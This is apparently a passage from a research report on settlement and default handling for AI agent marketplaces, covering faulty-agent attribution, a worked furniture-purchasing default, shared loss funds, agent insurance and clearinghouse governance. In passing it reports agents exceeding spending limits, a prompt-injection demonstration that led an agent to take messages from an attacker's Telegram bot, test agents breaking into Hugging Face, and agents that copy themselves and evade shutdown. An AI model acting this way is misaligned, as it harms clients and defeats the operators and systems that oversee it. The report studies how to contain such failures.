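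Without such documents, somebody has to reconstruct the fault from the agents' logs, and automatic methods for doing this are unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding the faulty agent from finding the exact step at which it went wrong, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the second is much harder. A settlement layer often needs to identify only the agent, since the agent's operator will pay. But *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) points out that existing methods often pick out a minor slip and miss the decisive error. A settlement layer that relies on them may therefore charge the wrong firm.

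### Honest operators in default

A strict evaluator protects clients but harms honest operators by rejecting some of their good work. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared an AI judge with human judges on 80 computer tasks. The AI judge passed none of the 60 tasks that humans failed, but it failed five of the 20 that humans passed. In *D3-Gym* (2026), an AI judge and a human disagreed on four of 52 task outputs, and each time the AI judge rejected work the human accepted. *D3-Gym* presents this strictness as an advantage because the goal was to select tasks for a dataset, and losing a few good ones was acceptable.

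If a settlement layer relies on a judge to identify defaults, most of the defaults it finds could be false. Suppose agents take on 1,000 jobs and 5% fail. A judge that catches every failure but wrongly rejects a quarter of the good work, as in the first study, would find 50 real defaults and about 238 false ones, so more than four in five of its findings would be wrong. The study's false rejection rate comes from only 20 tasks, but even at a tenth of that rate, about a third of the findings would be wrong.

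Formatting alone can have the same effect. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the escrow refunded the client whenever it could not read a judge's score. Reading the same scores more flexibly changed 67 of 91 such refunds into payments, 27 of them for answers that humans had found good enough.

In the software example, a false finding could cost the provider its $1,500 fee and $500 collateral, while Acme kept a working repair for free. The violation would also go on the agent's record, which could put its next job in a higher band and require more collateral. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan warn that such records can become unfair labels, but leave marketplaces to correct them.

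An operator can appeal, and RAILS then sends the job back to the verifiers with any new evidence. If the first verdict was a bad judgment, the operator may have no new evidence and could face the same verifiers again. An appeal to different verifiers would be fairer, though more expensive. RAILS sensibly requires stronger evidence as the harm becomes harder to undo. In the software job, a witness's statement is enough to hold the collateral, but the final settlement needs an attestation.

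## Freezing a defaulting agent and reassigning its open jobs

After an evaluator finds an agent in default, somebody has to stop its business, deal with its open jobs and pay for the damage. Clearinghouses call this a close-out. A hypothetical default shows how far a settlement layer could follow the same procedure.

A hotel company called Maple needs furniture for a new hotel and hires a purchasing agent run by a firm called Larch. Maple's mandate lets the agent spend up to $100,000, but only with sellers that Maple has approved. Larch will earn $3,000 for the job, which Maple has put in escrow, and has posted $4,000 of collateral. After a faulty update, the agent stops checking the list of approved sellers. A program that compares its orders with the list exposes the breach, and the evaluator declares a default. By then the agent has 40 open orders, and Maple's $100,000 is in five places:

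| Where the money is | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid for goods already delivered | $14,000 |
| Escrow for 35 open orders | $51,000 |
| Paid directly to the sellers for five open orders | $9,000 |
| Escrow for three jobs subcontracted to other agents | $6,000 |
| Not yet spent | $20,000 |

The settlement layer then takes five steps:

1. It refuses any new spending by the agent, which protects the last $20,000.
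2. It freezes the $57,000 in escrow for orders and subcontracted jobs, along with Larch's $3,000 fee.
3. It sorts the 40 orders into those to complete, cancel or transfer.
4. It finds a substitute for Larch's agent and for any subcontracted agent that cannot continue.
5. It pays the losses from Larch's fee and collateral.

### Refusing new obligations

A clearinghouse can cut off a member in one place because every trade it guarantees passes through it. A settlement layer can do the same if it checks the agent's permission at every payment. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that checked its spending limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its company had authorised $20,000 by mistake and cut the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent still closed a deal above the new limit. Gong recommends putting spending caps and revocation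 rights as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

Stopping new payments does not recall those already sent. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the payment may still complete minutes later, or may already have gone through. In the Larch default, four direct payments totaling $7,000 have already gone through when the freeze begins. The fifth and last, for $2,000, completes three minutes later.

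Nandi and colleagues propose that a payment service record every payment before authorising it. Once the service stops accepting new payments, the list of recorded payments stops growing, and staff can work through it until they know what happened to each one. A proof-checking program confirmed that these rules are enough to rule out further payments and account for the earlier ones. In 864 generated tests with a simulated payment provider, the service resolved 768 cases and correctly left the other 96 open.

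The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service. If Larch's agent has a second set of credentials, it can keep paying, and the service's records will look exactly as they would if it had stopped.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, has a blunter freeze. An agent's owner can block all of the agent's new actions at any time, and the block stays in place after a restart. The system also rejects every request still waiting for human approval, so Maple would have to resubmit any legitimate purchases that were waiting.

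### Freezing the escrows

The settlement layer now holds $60,000. Larch is due $7,000 of this, made up of its $3,000 fee and $4,000 for a subcontracted job that another of its own agents is doing. Keeping that money hurts nobody else, and a clearinghouse likewise holds back what it would have paid a defaulter. The remaining $53,000 is meant for other people. Twenty approved sellers, owed a total of $28,000, have already shipped their goods.

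A clearinghouse would keep paying the firms on the other side, as it paid Alder when Cedar failed. The freeze makes these sellers wait, though they had no part in the default. If they can borrow at 12% a year, a six-day delay costs the 20 sellers only about $55 in total. But a small seller may need its $1,400 that week to buy supplies, and if it then fails to deliver to someone else, the freeze has caused another default.

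The draft escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues could turn the delay into a loss, because it has no way to replace the evaluator who releases the money. If Larch's agent acted as evaluator for its own purchases, as the draft allows, nobody could pay the sellers once the agent was frozen. An add-on program that blocked approvals would have the same effect.

Neither kind of freeze stops the refund at the deadline. Maple would have the furniture, but the sellers would not be paid, and the $28,000 would return to the wallet that created the jobs. If that wallet belongs to Larch's agent, the refund goes to the defaulter.

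Some purchases also have deadlines. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, buying something like a flight needs a payment hold that expires when the seller's reservation does. The buyer loses the seat if the freeze outlasts the reservation, even if the settlement layer later approves the purchase.

A fairer rule would freeze only what is due to Larch, keep paying other firms on proof of delivery, and extend the deadlines of any job under review. A replacement evaluator would have to be ready before the default, which is a small cost compared with $28,000 of unpaid deliveries. In the example, the settlement layer has a replacement ready, and the 20 sellers are paid as the furniture arrives.

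### Completing, cancelling or transferring the orders

The clearinghouse could treat Cedar's 80,000 barrels as one position because they were all alike. Forty orders for different goods do not offset each other, so each needs its own decision.

| Decision | Situation | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Approved seller, goods already shipped | 20 | $28,000 |
| Cancel | Seller not approved | 12 | $18,000 |
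| Transfer | Approved seller, delivery still to be arranged | 8 | $14,000 |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for agents that hand tasks to one another, would base the choice mainly on whether a step is reversible. Software could reassign a task automatically if a mistake can be undone, while an important, irreversible task would go to a person or stop at once. By that rule, software could handle most of Larch's orders, but a person should decide on goods a seller has made to order.

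Seven of the 12 orders to cancel have payments in escrow, totalling $9,000. Sellers have not started work on five of these orders, so the settlement layer refunds their $6,000 in full. The other two sellers have already made furniture to order, for $3,000, so the settlement layer pays them a total of $1,200 in compensation and refunds the remaining $1,800. Reid and colleagues point out that unauthorised deals are hard to reverse because the other side may already have shipped goods, set aside stock or hired subcontractors.

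Whether the two sellers deserve compensation depends on what they could have known. If the agent presented a signed mandate listing Maple's approved sellers, a seller missing from the list had fair warning. If the list was private, the seller did nothing wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends writing cancellation terms into the agreement, so that nobody has to argue about this after a default.

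The agent paid the other five unapproved sellers directly, so the settlement layer can only request a refund of the $9,000. Three sellers return a total of $5,000. The other two keep the remaining $4,000, including the payment that completed after the freeze, and deliver nothing.

### Finding substitutes

A firm called Oak agrees to finish the purchasing for $1,600, which comes out of Larch's escrowed fee. Oak replaces the 12 cancelled orders at the original prices and takes on the eight that need transferring. The sellers on five of those eight accept Oak as the buyer on the old terms, so Oak can take over $9,000 of orders unchanged.

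The draft by Crapis and colleagues has no way to change the client or the provider once a job is funded, so even this simple transfer would be awkward. The evaluator would have to reject the job, which refunds the money, and Oak would have to create a new one. In between, the seller has no protection, and either side can reopen the price. A clearinghouse avoids this gap because its rules let it move a contract from one member to another.

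The other three sellers withdraw. Their orders, worth $5,000, were for standard desks and lamps, so Oak invites bids for the same goods, much as a clearinghouse auctions a defaulter's position. The cheapest offers total $5,800, which is $800 more than the original orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that a defaulter pay this kind of difference. Auctioning carries over well from clearinghouses here because many sellers can price a standard desk without knowing anything about Larch or its agent.

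*Intelligent AI Delegation* also suggests naming a backup agent in the contract, much like the buyers FTX planned to arrange in advance. If the original agent missed a checkpoint, the job and its payment would pass to the backup automatically. The backup should run on a different model, since an agent with the same faulty update would probably make the same mistake. The framework also proposes waiting periods and rising fees for repeated reassignment, because a job could pass back and forth between barely capable agents, or one failure could set off a wave of transfers, as one forced sale can trigger others.

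The three subcontracted jobs are harder to price. One agent, run by another firm, has booked delivery vans for $1,000. It carries on and gets paid when the vans arrive.

Another independent agent is matching invoices to Maple's accounts for $1,000, using a login it received through Larch's agent. When an agent looks suspect, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the system cancel access all along the chain of delegation. This is a sensible precaution, but it also locks out the invoice agent partway through its work. Replacements would need to see Maple's accounts to price the job, so inviting bids would mean showing the accounts to every bidder. Maple instead spends two days arranging a new login for the original agent, which charges $200 for repeating work.

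Larch runs the third agent itself, so the settlement layer freezes it too. The agent was halfway through writing a $4,000 program to link the hotel's stock records to its ordering system. Half a program has no market price, but an experiment in *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) gives some idea of what it is worth.

KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent at set points in 75 software tasks and gave its files to successor agents. At 110 of those points, the task still needed work. Successors given only the files finished the task in 13.6% to 23.6% of these cases, depending on the model. With the most useful type of record of the first agent's work, they finished it in 23.6% to 28.2%. Across all the tasks, records also cut successors' median number of steps by 20% to 59%. The models were fairly small, openly downloadable ones, and stronger models would presumably finish more.

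Suppose a successor spends $600 on each attempt and gets paid only if it succeeds. To break even, it has to charge about $4,400 if its chance of success is 13.6%, and about $2,100 if its chance is 28.2%. If a fresh start costs $4,000, the half-finished program is worthless in the first case and worth up to $1,900 in the second. So a good record may be worth as much as the code, at least for a job like this.

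A settlement layer could therefore require agents to file a running log of their work, as a clearinghouse keeps records of its members' positions. LCH lost about 36 hours in 2008 because it lacked usable data on Lehman's clients. The software that runs the agent should write the log, since a faulty agent may record its work inaccurately. Larch kept no log, so its replacement has to start over, and charges $4,500 because less time is left.

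### Paying for the default

The close-out costs $6,700 in total:

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct payments that two sellers kept | $4,000 |
| Compensation for two cancelled orders | $1,200 |
| Higher price for the desks and lamps | $800 |
| Higher price for the software | $500 |
| Repeated invoice work | $200 |

Larch pays first, as a defaulting member does in a clearinghouse. Larch's fee has $1,400 left after Oak's $1,600, and together with the $4,000 in collateral it covers $5,400. Larch still owes the remaining $1,300, but Maple bears it if Larch cannot pay.

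Most of the loss came from money that had already been paid out, unlike the loss on a clearinghouse member's open position. If the mandate had required escrow for every order, the loss would have been $2,700, and Larch's own money would have covered it twice over. A settlement layer might therefore base collateral on the amount an agent can pay out directly, not on its whole budget. If escrow is compulsory, however, some sellers will refuse to wait for their money.

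### Payments outside the freeze

Even a well-run freeze can stop only money that has not yet reached a seller. A direct x402 payment goes straight to the seller, so there is nothing left to freeze. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes how Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol instead puts x402 payments into one escrow shared by all jobs and pays the provider later in a separate transfer. A freeze can still stop the payment before that transfer.

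The settlement layer has to freeze the right account. The escrow pays an address recorded for the job, not the wallet the agent lists for direct payments in the public ERC-8004 registry. Freezing only the listed wallet would leave the escrow money unfrozen.

The agent may also pay by another route. Reid and colleagues note that there is no way to halt an agent across several platforms at once. No standards body has brought the platforms' operators together to build one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everybody's business. An outsider can also lure an agent away from a controlled system. Reid and colleagues cite a Zenity Labs demonstration in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat connection and take messages through it from an attacker's bot on Telegram.

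Some exchanges involve no payment. Larch's agent might hold prepaid credits with a cloud provider, or offer Maple's supplier list to another agent in return for work. A settlement layer has no transfer to refuse in either case. It might detect a sudden drop in an agent's spending, but spending would also drop if the agent had finished its job.

The agent can also do harm without buying anything. If Larch's agent still has its login to Maple's stock system, it can delete the records while its payments are frozen. In July 2026, agents under test used computer access, not purchases, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Maple has to cancel the logins itself, or the settlement layer needs an agreement that lets it instruct Maple's systems to cancel them as soon as it declares a default.

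### Cutting off compute, data and services

A defender of payment freezes could reply that an agent without a budget should soon stop, because almost everything it does requires buying computing time, data or other agents' services. Reid and colleagues list caps on total spending among the few ways to contain an agent that copies itself onto new machines, since every copy needs computing time. A cap could limit the number of copies even if nobody knew where they were.

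The freeze works if the agent pays as it goes, pays only from accounts the settlement layer controls, and has nobody else to pay its bills. Otherwise the freeze is slow or has no effect. If Larch's agent uses $4 of computing time an hour and has $100 of prepaid credit, it can run for 25 hours after the freeze. If Larch pays its cloud bill by bank transfer every month, the agent can run until Larch shuts it down. An agent on its operator's own computers, or on stolen computing time, makes no payments for the settlement layer to block.

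Reid and colleagues regard an agent that can copy itself, obtain computing time and evade shutdown as close to the limit of what its deployer can control. A budget cut is more useful against an agent that needs many machines or weeks of work to do damage, but does little once an agent has the access it needs. Deleting Maple's stock records, for example, would take minutes and cost almost nothing.

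## A shared fund for losses caused by agents

Larch's default left a $1,300 loss that its fee and collateral did not cover, and Maple bears that loss if Larch cannot pay. In a clearinghouse, the default fund would pay it. Operators of AI agents could set up a similar fund to compensate clients once a defaulter's own money ran out.

### What makes a default fund work

Clearing members can insure each other because there are fairly few of them and the clearinghouse knows what each one owes. The clearinghouse can also estimate what a default would cost, and members can press it to restrain anyone who takes too much risk. Agent operators only partly meet these conditions.

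A fund could keep its membership small by choosing whom to admit. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that several organisations deploy under agreed rules from agents on the open internet, where no central authority exists. A fund is plausible among organisations with agreed rules, because somebody can vet members and collect their contributions. On the open internet, an operator could pay a small contribution, cause a large loss and disappear.

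Exposures are harder to know. A settlement layer can measure how much money an agent can pay out, but not how much damage it could do with a login. The fund would also need to know which model each operator uses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, lists figures that nobody tracks systematically, such as the share of agents that depend on the same model providers and cloud companies. A fund could require its members to report which providers they use, but an operator can switch models overnight. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so gains if the plan succeeds.

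The cost of a default is also hard to model. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per use of AI fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. But the largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is now seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false AI search summary.

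A short history does not rule out insurance, however. Trout and colleagues point out that early insurers of nuclear power estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. The insurers had little data, but they employed engineers and inspected the plants.

Nuclear power also offers the best precedent for operators monitoring each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear companies set up an institute that accredits operators and organises peer inspections. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents then fell sharply. But a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while an agent may change between inspections, and its operator may not want competitors reading its instructions and client files. Trout and colleagues suggest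 a mutual insurer for the few companies that develop the most advanced models, rather than for the many firms that run agents on them.

### Fifty operators and one model

Suppose 50 operators form a fund. Each has a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year, and each default costs the fund $100,000 after the operator's collateral. If the defaults are independent, the fund can expect one a year, with these probabilities:

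| Defaults in a year | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 19% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | 2% |

If each operator contributes $4,000, the fund holds $200,000, enough for two defaults. It falls short in about 8% of years. Contributions of $8,000 would cover four defaults and be enough in more than 99% of years. With 500 operators, $3,600 each would meet the same standard, because the share of operators that default varies less from year to year in a larger group.

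Suppose 40 of the 50 operators run on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that makes them all default. If it fails, the fund owes $4 million and has $200,000, or 5% of that. If the ten unaffected operators had to make up the difference, each would owe $380,000, which is 95 times its original contribution.

The shared model raises the chance of exhausting the fund only from about 8% to 9%, but it raises the average uncovered loss from about $10,000 a year to $48,000. In the 99 years out of 100 when the model doesn't break, this pool looks exactly like one with independent members. The fund's own record would therefore probably give no warning, much as Nasdaq's tests gave little warning of Aas's default.

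Adding members does not help if they use the same model. With 500 operators, 400 would fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) shows mathematically that when agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents join.

A better approach is to treat all the operators on one model as a single large member. To cover 40 operators failing together, each of the 50 would have to contribute $80,000, not much less than the $100,000 needed for full collateral. If the fund instead allowed at most ten operators on any model, and five models each had a 1% chance of breaking, contributions of $24,000 would be enough more than 99% of the time, assuming the models break independently. But the limit might be hard to apply, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

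### How alike different models are

Different models often seem to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice test and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first test and 42% on the second. Random guessing would have produced 33% and 13%. Errors were more similar among models from the same company or with the same architecture, and among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

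These figures show which mistake two models make when both fail, but a fund also depends on how often they fail on the same job. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some evidence on this. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would probably have easily beaten the best model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 rarely failed at once.

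Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked at random. Every firm was hiring for the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to it. Still, the result suggests that a fund cannot assume operators with different models will make independent decisions.

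Better models may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, cites earlier work showing that models agree more as they become more capable. It adds that the errors of such agents can compound over time when they act in the same market. Telling agents to act differently may not help much either. In experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models made more similar choices than people did even with no incentive to agree, and people were much better at diverging when diverging was rewarded.

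Test answers are only indirect evidence about defaults. The closest real example of a shared failure may be OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. Businesses that used the model got the change at the same time, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Trout and colleagues note that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. A backup is useful in an outage, but a faulty agent often keeps running and produces plausible results, so its operator may see no reason to switch. Nobody has measured how often a model fails in a way that would put many operators in default, so the 1% in the example is a guess.

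### Careless members

A fund can also increase the number of defaults by making its members less careful, a problem that insurers call moral hazard. Suppose each operator's default would cause a $100,000 loss, and each can spend $1,500 a year on checks that cut its chance of default from 4% to 2%. The checks prevent an average of $2,000 of losses a year, so they are worth buying. But in a fund of 50 that shares losses equally, an operator bears only a fiftieth of its own loss, so the checks save it just $40 a year. If all 50 skip the checks, each pays an average of $4,000 a year for defaults, compared with $3,500 for defaults and checks together if all 50 buy them.

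One remedy is to make the operator pay the first part of any loss, as a clearinghouse does by using the defaulter's money first. In this example, the operator would have to pay about the first $75,000 for the checks to be worth buying, leaving the fund to cover only the last $25,000. If the checks cost $500 instead of $1,500, paying about the first $24,000 would be enough, but many small operators, like Juniper, could not pay even that.

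Another remedy is to charge each operator according to its record. This also addresses adverse selection, the tendency of careful members to leave a fund that charges everyone the same. Suppose half the operators have a 1% chance of default and the other half 3%. A flat price of $2,000 overcharges each careful operator by $1,000. If the careful operators leave, the price for the rest rises to $3,000.

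Defaults are too rare to be much use in judging one operator. An operator with a 2% annual chance of default has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and a careless operator with a 4% annual chance still has a 66% chance. An operator's record would need to include smaller failures, as RAILS passports do. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also propose publishing ratings of the underlying models, which a fund could use to set a price for each model.

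The price should also depend on how many other members use the same model. In the example, a failure of the popular model already exhausts the fund, so each additional operator using it adds a 1% chance of another $100,000 in uncovered losses. A surcharge of about $1,000 a year would make the operator pay for that expected loss. Without it, each operator would choose the model that suited it best, and the fund would bear the risk of many of them choosing the same one.

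Finally, the fund could expel careless members. Expulsion hurts clearing members because they lose direct access to the market. It would hurt an agent operator only if clients insisted on hiring members of the fund, and even then the owner could return with a new company. Expulsion would also be useless after a failure that involved many members, since a fund that expelled 40 of its 50 members would have too few left to continue.

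### Who else could pay

An operators' fund is one way to cover these losses. Other arrangements could bring in money from outside the group of operators, but each has a limit and leaves some losses uncovered.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Limit | Main losses left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' fund | All members | The fund and any capped further calls | Shared failures larger than the fund |
| Commercial insurance | The insurer, funded by premiums | Usually tens of millions of dollars | Failures of model providers, some high-risk uses |
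| Staked pool | Investors who deposit money | The pool's balance | Losses its rules do not recognise |
| Platform guarantee | The platform, partly through its fees | Whatever the platform promises | Jobs arranged elsewhere |
| Public backstop | Taxpayers | Set by law | Ordinary losses |

### Commercial insurance

An insurer that also covers houses and ships can spread the risk of a model failure far more widely than 50 agent operators can. Some insurers already sell policies for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million per organisation. It tests a client's models before covering them and refuses anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

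Cowbell, a US insurer, will start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 for smaller businesses that use agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output, among other failures. It can pay for money the business fails to recover, the cost of investigating the incident, and the bills an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop. The article gives no limit for the cover. The $4,000 that two unapproved sellers kept in the Larch default looks like a loss the business failed to recover.

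These policies, like the operators' fund, are weakest when many claims arrive together. Trout and colleagues say insurers currently control this risk by setting low limits and excluding large-scale outages at model providers. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but was worried about a fault in a widely used model leading to thousands of claims at once. The exclusion for outages may also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs nobody can show whether the model or the operator's own software caused the loss.

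Many businesses already have some cover but don't know how far it extends. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under general policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and is considering others for agents, according to Hindustan Times. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* notes that "absolute" exclusions have also appeared in some policies for company directors and professionals. A firm could therefore lose its cover at the next renewal even if it hasn't changed how it uses agents.

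Insurers can also demand precautions, which is their main answer to moral hazard. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC bases the price and availability of its cover on audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Certification requires an agent to reach set scores in tests that an outside party runs every quarter. ISO 42001, a broader international standard, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require firms to take particular steps to get certified. Certification tests measure an operator's precautions directly, so the insurer does not have to wait years for defaults. But AIUC writes the standard and sells the insurance, which gives it a reason to keep the test easy enough for customers to pass.

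### Staked pools and platform guarantees

A staked pool would work much like Hyperliquid's vault, but would back agents' work instead of leveraged trades. The pool's investors need not run agents, so a failure in a model that many agents share would not necessarily leave them short of money. But they might withdraw as soon as a large claim looked likely, so the pool would have to lock deposits for longer than claims take to appear. A pool that paid automatically could cover only losses that its software could verify, such as a missing payment, and would leave out most disputes about quality.

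A marketplace that connects clients with agents could instead promise refunds of up to, say, $1,000 per job and recover the cost through its fees. Hua and colleagues compare their proposal with ride and home-sharing services, which combine deposits with insurance and leave the platform or the provider to bear any remaining loss. The marketplace would see every job on its own system and could suspend a careless operator at once, which a fund run by competitors might be slow to do.

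But agents on one platform often share software. Security researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building business agents, that could have exposed customer data and affected every agent on it. If criminals had found the flaw first, all the customers could have claimed on a shared fund at once. A platform might also refuse to pay unless it has made a binding promise in advance. Hyperliquid's foundation, for example, decided to refund the JELLY traders only after the loss.

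### A public backstop

Only a government could pay for the largest disasters. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They propose using industry mutuals and catastrophe bonds up to the limit of what the market can bear, with governments taking on part of the risk beyond it. (Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens.) Some industry officials have called for the US government to back AI companies' liabilities, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

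The closest precedent is terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover so abruptly that major construction projects stopped and airlines grounded flights until governments stepped in. The US now has a permanent office that asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a specified terrorist attack. Trout and colleagues suggest using an AI-enabled attack as one of these scenarios, which would at least produce an estimate of losses before anyone set a limit on public money.

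A backstop for AI would also need rules against carelessness, since developers and operators would keep the profits from risky agents while taxpayers paid for the worst failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators' tools for keeping the financial system stable focus on human failure rather than failures that arise between agents. A government that insured agents would therefore need its own way to limit how many could fail together. The loss in the fifty-operator example is only $4 million, far too small for a public backstop, and an insurer that excluded model failures would not pay it either. Unless the model's developer accepted liability, the operators' clients would bear most of the loss.

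## Who would govern the settlement layer

A shared fund needs someone to set contributions, limit how many members use the same model and decide which claims to pay. A settlement layer also needs someone to admit operators, demand collateral and declare defaults. In most markets a single company, the clearinghouse, makes all of these decisions, and the law restricts how.

### Who controls a clearinghouse

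Some clearinghouses belong to their members and others to outside shareholders. The banks and brokers that use DTCC, NSCC's parent, also own it. The London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, and its clearinghouse, LME Clear, ultimately belong to Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing. The High Court's *Elliott Associates v London Metal Exchange* (2023) describes both as profit-making companies whose boards owe duties to shareholders and public duties as regulators.

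US clearinghouse boards must consider more than their owners' interests. The SEC's rule (eCFR) requires a clearinghouse to put safety and efficiency first and to consider the interests of its members' customers. The CFTC's rule (FindLaw) also requires major decisions to reflect the legitimate interests of members and their clients. The board must publicly disclose decisions that have a broad market impact and establish in advance who is accountable for risk decisions in an emergency. Both rules resemble the international principles of 2012.

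A board could claim to meet general duties like these while favouring one side, so regulators also specify who must sit on it. According to the SEC's *Clearing Agency Governance and Conflicts of Interest*, a fact sheet on rules adopted in 2023, a majority of directors must be independent. If members hold most of the voting rights, the minimum falls to 34%. Directors must report conflicts of interest promptly, and the board must record how it considered members' views on major changes to risk management.

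Members and clients also advise clearinghouses through risk committees. The CFTC's *Governance Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2023) requires clearinghouses to consult a committee of members and clients on anything that could materially affect their risk, but the board makes the decision. EU law goes a little further. It gives committee seats to members, clients and independent directors, allows none of these groups a majority, and requires the clearinghouse to tell its supervisor when the board rejects the committee's advice. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

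Supervisors can reject a clearinghouse's rules or fine it. If it fails, the state can take control of it, as Sweden plans to do if Nasdaq Clearing fails. The SEC's rule also requires each clearinghouse to plan for its own recovery or orderly wind-down.

These rules work reasonably well when a board has weeks to decide. In March 2022, the LME had a few hours.

### The nickel crisis

Between 4 and 8 March 2022 the price of the LME's main nickel contract, for delivery in three months, more than trebled. Traders who had sold nickel they did not own were losing money, and some bought it back to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), issued by the UK's financial regulator when it fined the LME, gives the sequence:

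| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 March, 1:00 a.m. | Just under $30,000 | Electronic trading opens |
| Monday, 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Electronic trading closes |
| Tuesday 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off automatic price limits |
| Tuesday, 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Price has doubled since Monday evening |
| Tuesday, 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 | Price has fallen back |
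| Tuesday, 8:15 a.m. | | The LME suspends nickel trading |

Members were already struggling to pay. Margin calls on Friday had totalled a record $3.5 billion, and Monday morning's call set another record of $5.1 billion. Several members paid late, and one still had not paid by the end of the day.

If LME Clear had called for margin at a price of about $80,000 a tonne, members would have owed roughly $20 billion, and several would probably have defaulted. A firm that had sold 1,000 tonnes would have owed $29.7 million for the rise since Monday evening alone. At 12:05 p.m. the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion in total. The cancellation released buyers who had paid the highest prices, spared firms that had sold nickel earlier from the largest margin calls, and wiped out the profits of those who had sold on Tuesday morning. The LME justified it by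 citing the danger of defaults, according to Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023).

The LME could have let the trades stand and used its default procedure, which takes the defaulters' own money first. Instead, it cancelled the trades, which made the winning side pay. The Hyperliquid validators similarly made the winning side pay in the JELLY episode. Multiple defaults might have done more damage than the cancellation, but nobody can check, because the cancellation prevented them.

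The LME had also helped to create the emergency. Its price limits were supposed to reject orders too far from the current price, but its staff treated them as protection against typing errors. When the limits blocked genuine orders, the Hong Kong team widened them and then switched them off. Senior managers in London had discussed suspending the market on Monday, but nobody had briefed Hong Kong or told the team to call if the price kept rising. A board member woke at about 5:30 a.m. and saw the prices on his phone. The managers who suspended trading did not learn until the next day that the limits were off.

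The LME also could not see the large private contracts made outside the exchange, which were the main cause of the price swings. A settlement layer would likewise be unable to see payments made through other systems.

### The courts and the regulator

Elliott, a group of investment funds, claimed it had lost about $456 million in profits on the cancelled trades, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed it had lost about $15 million. Neither was a member of the LME, but both had accepted its rules by trading through members. One of those rules let the LME cancel any trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate".

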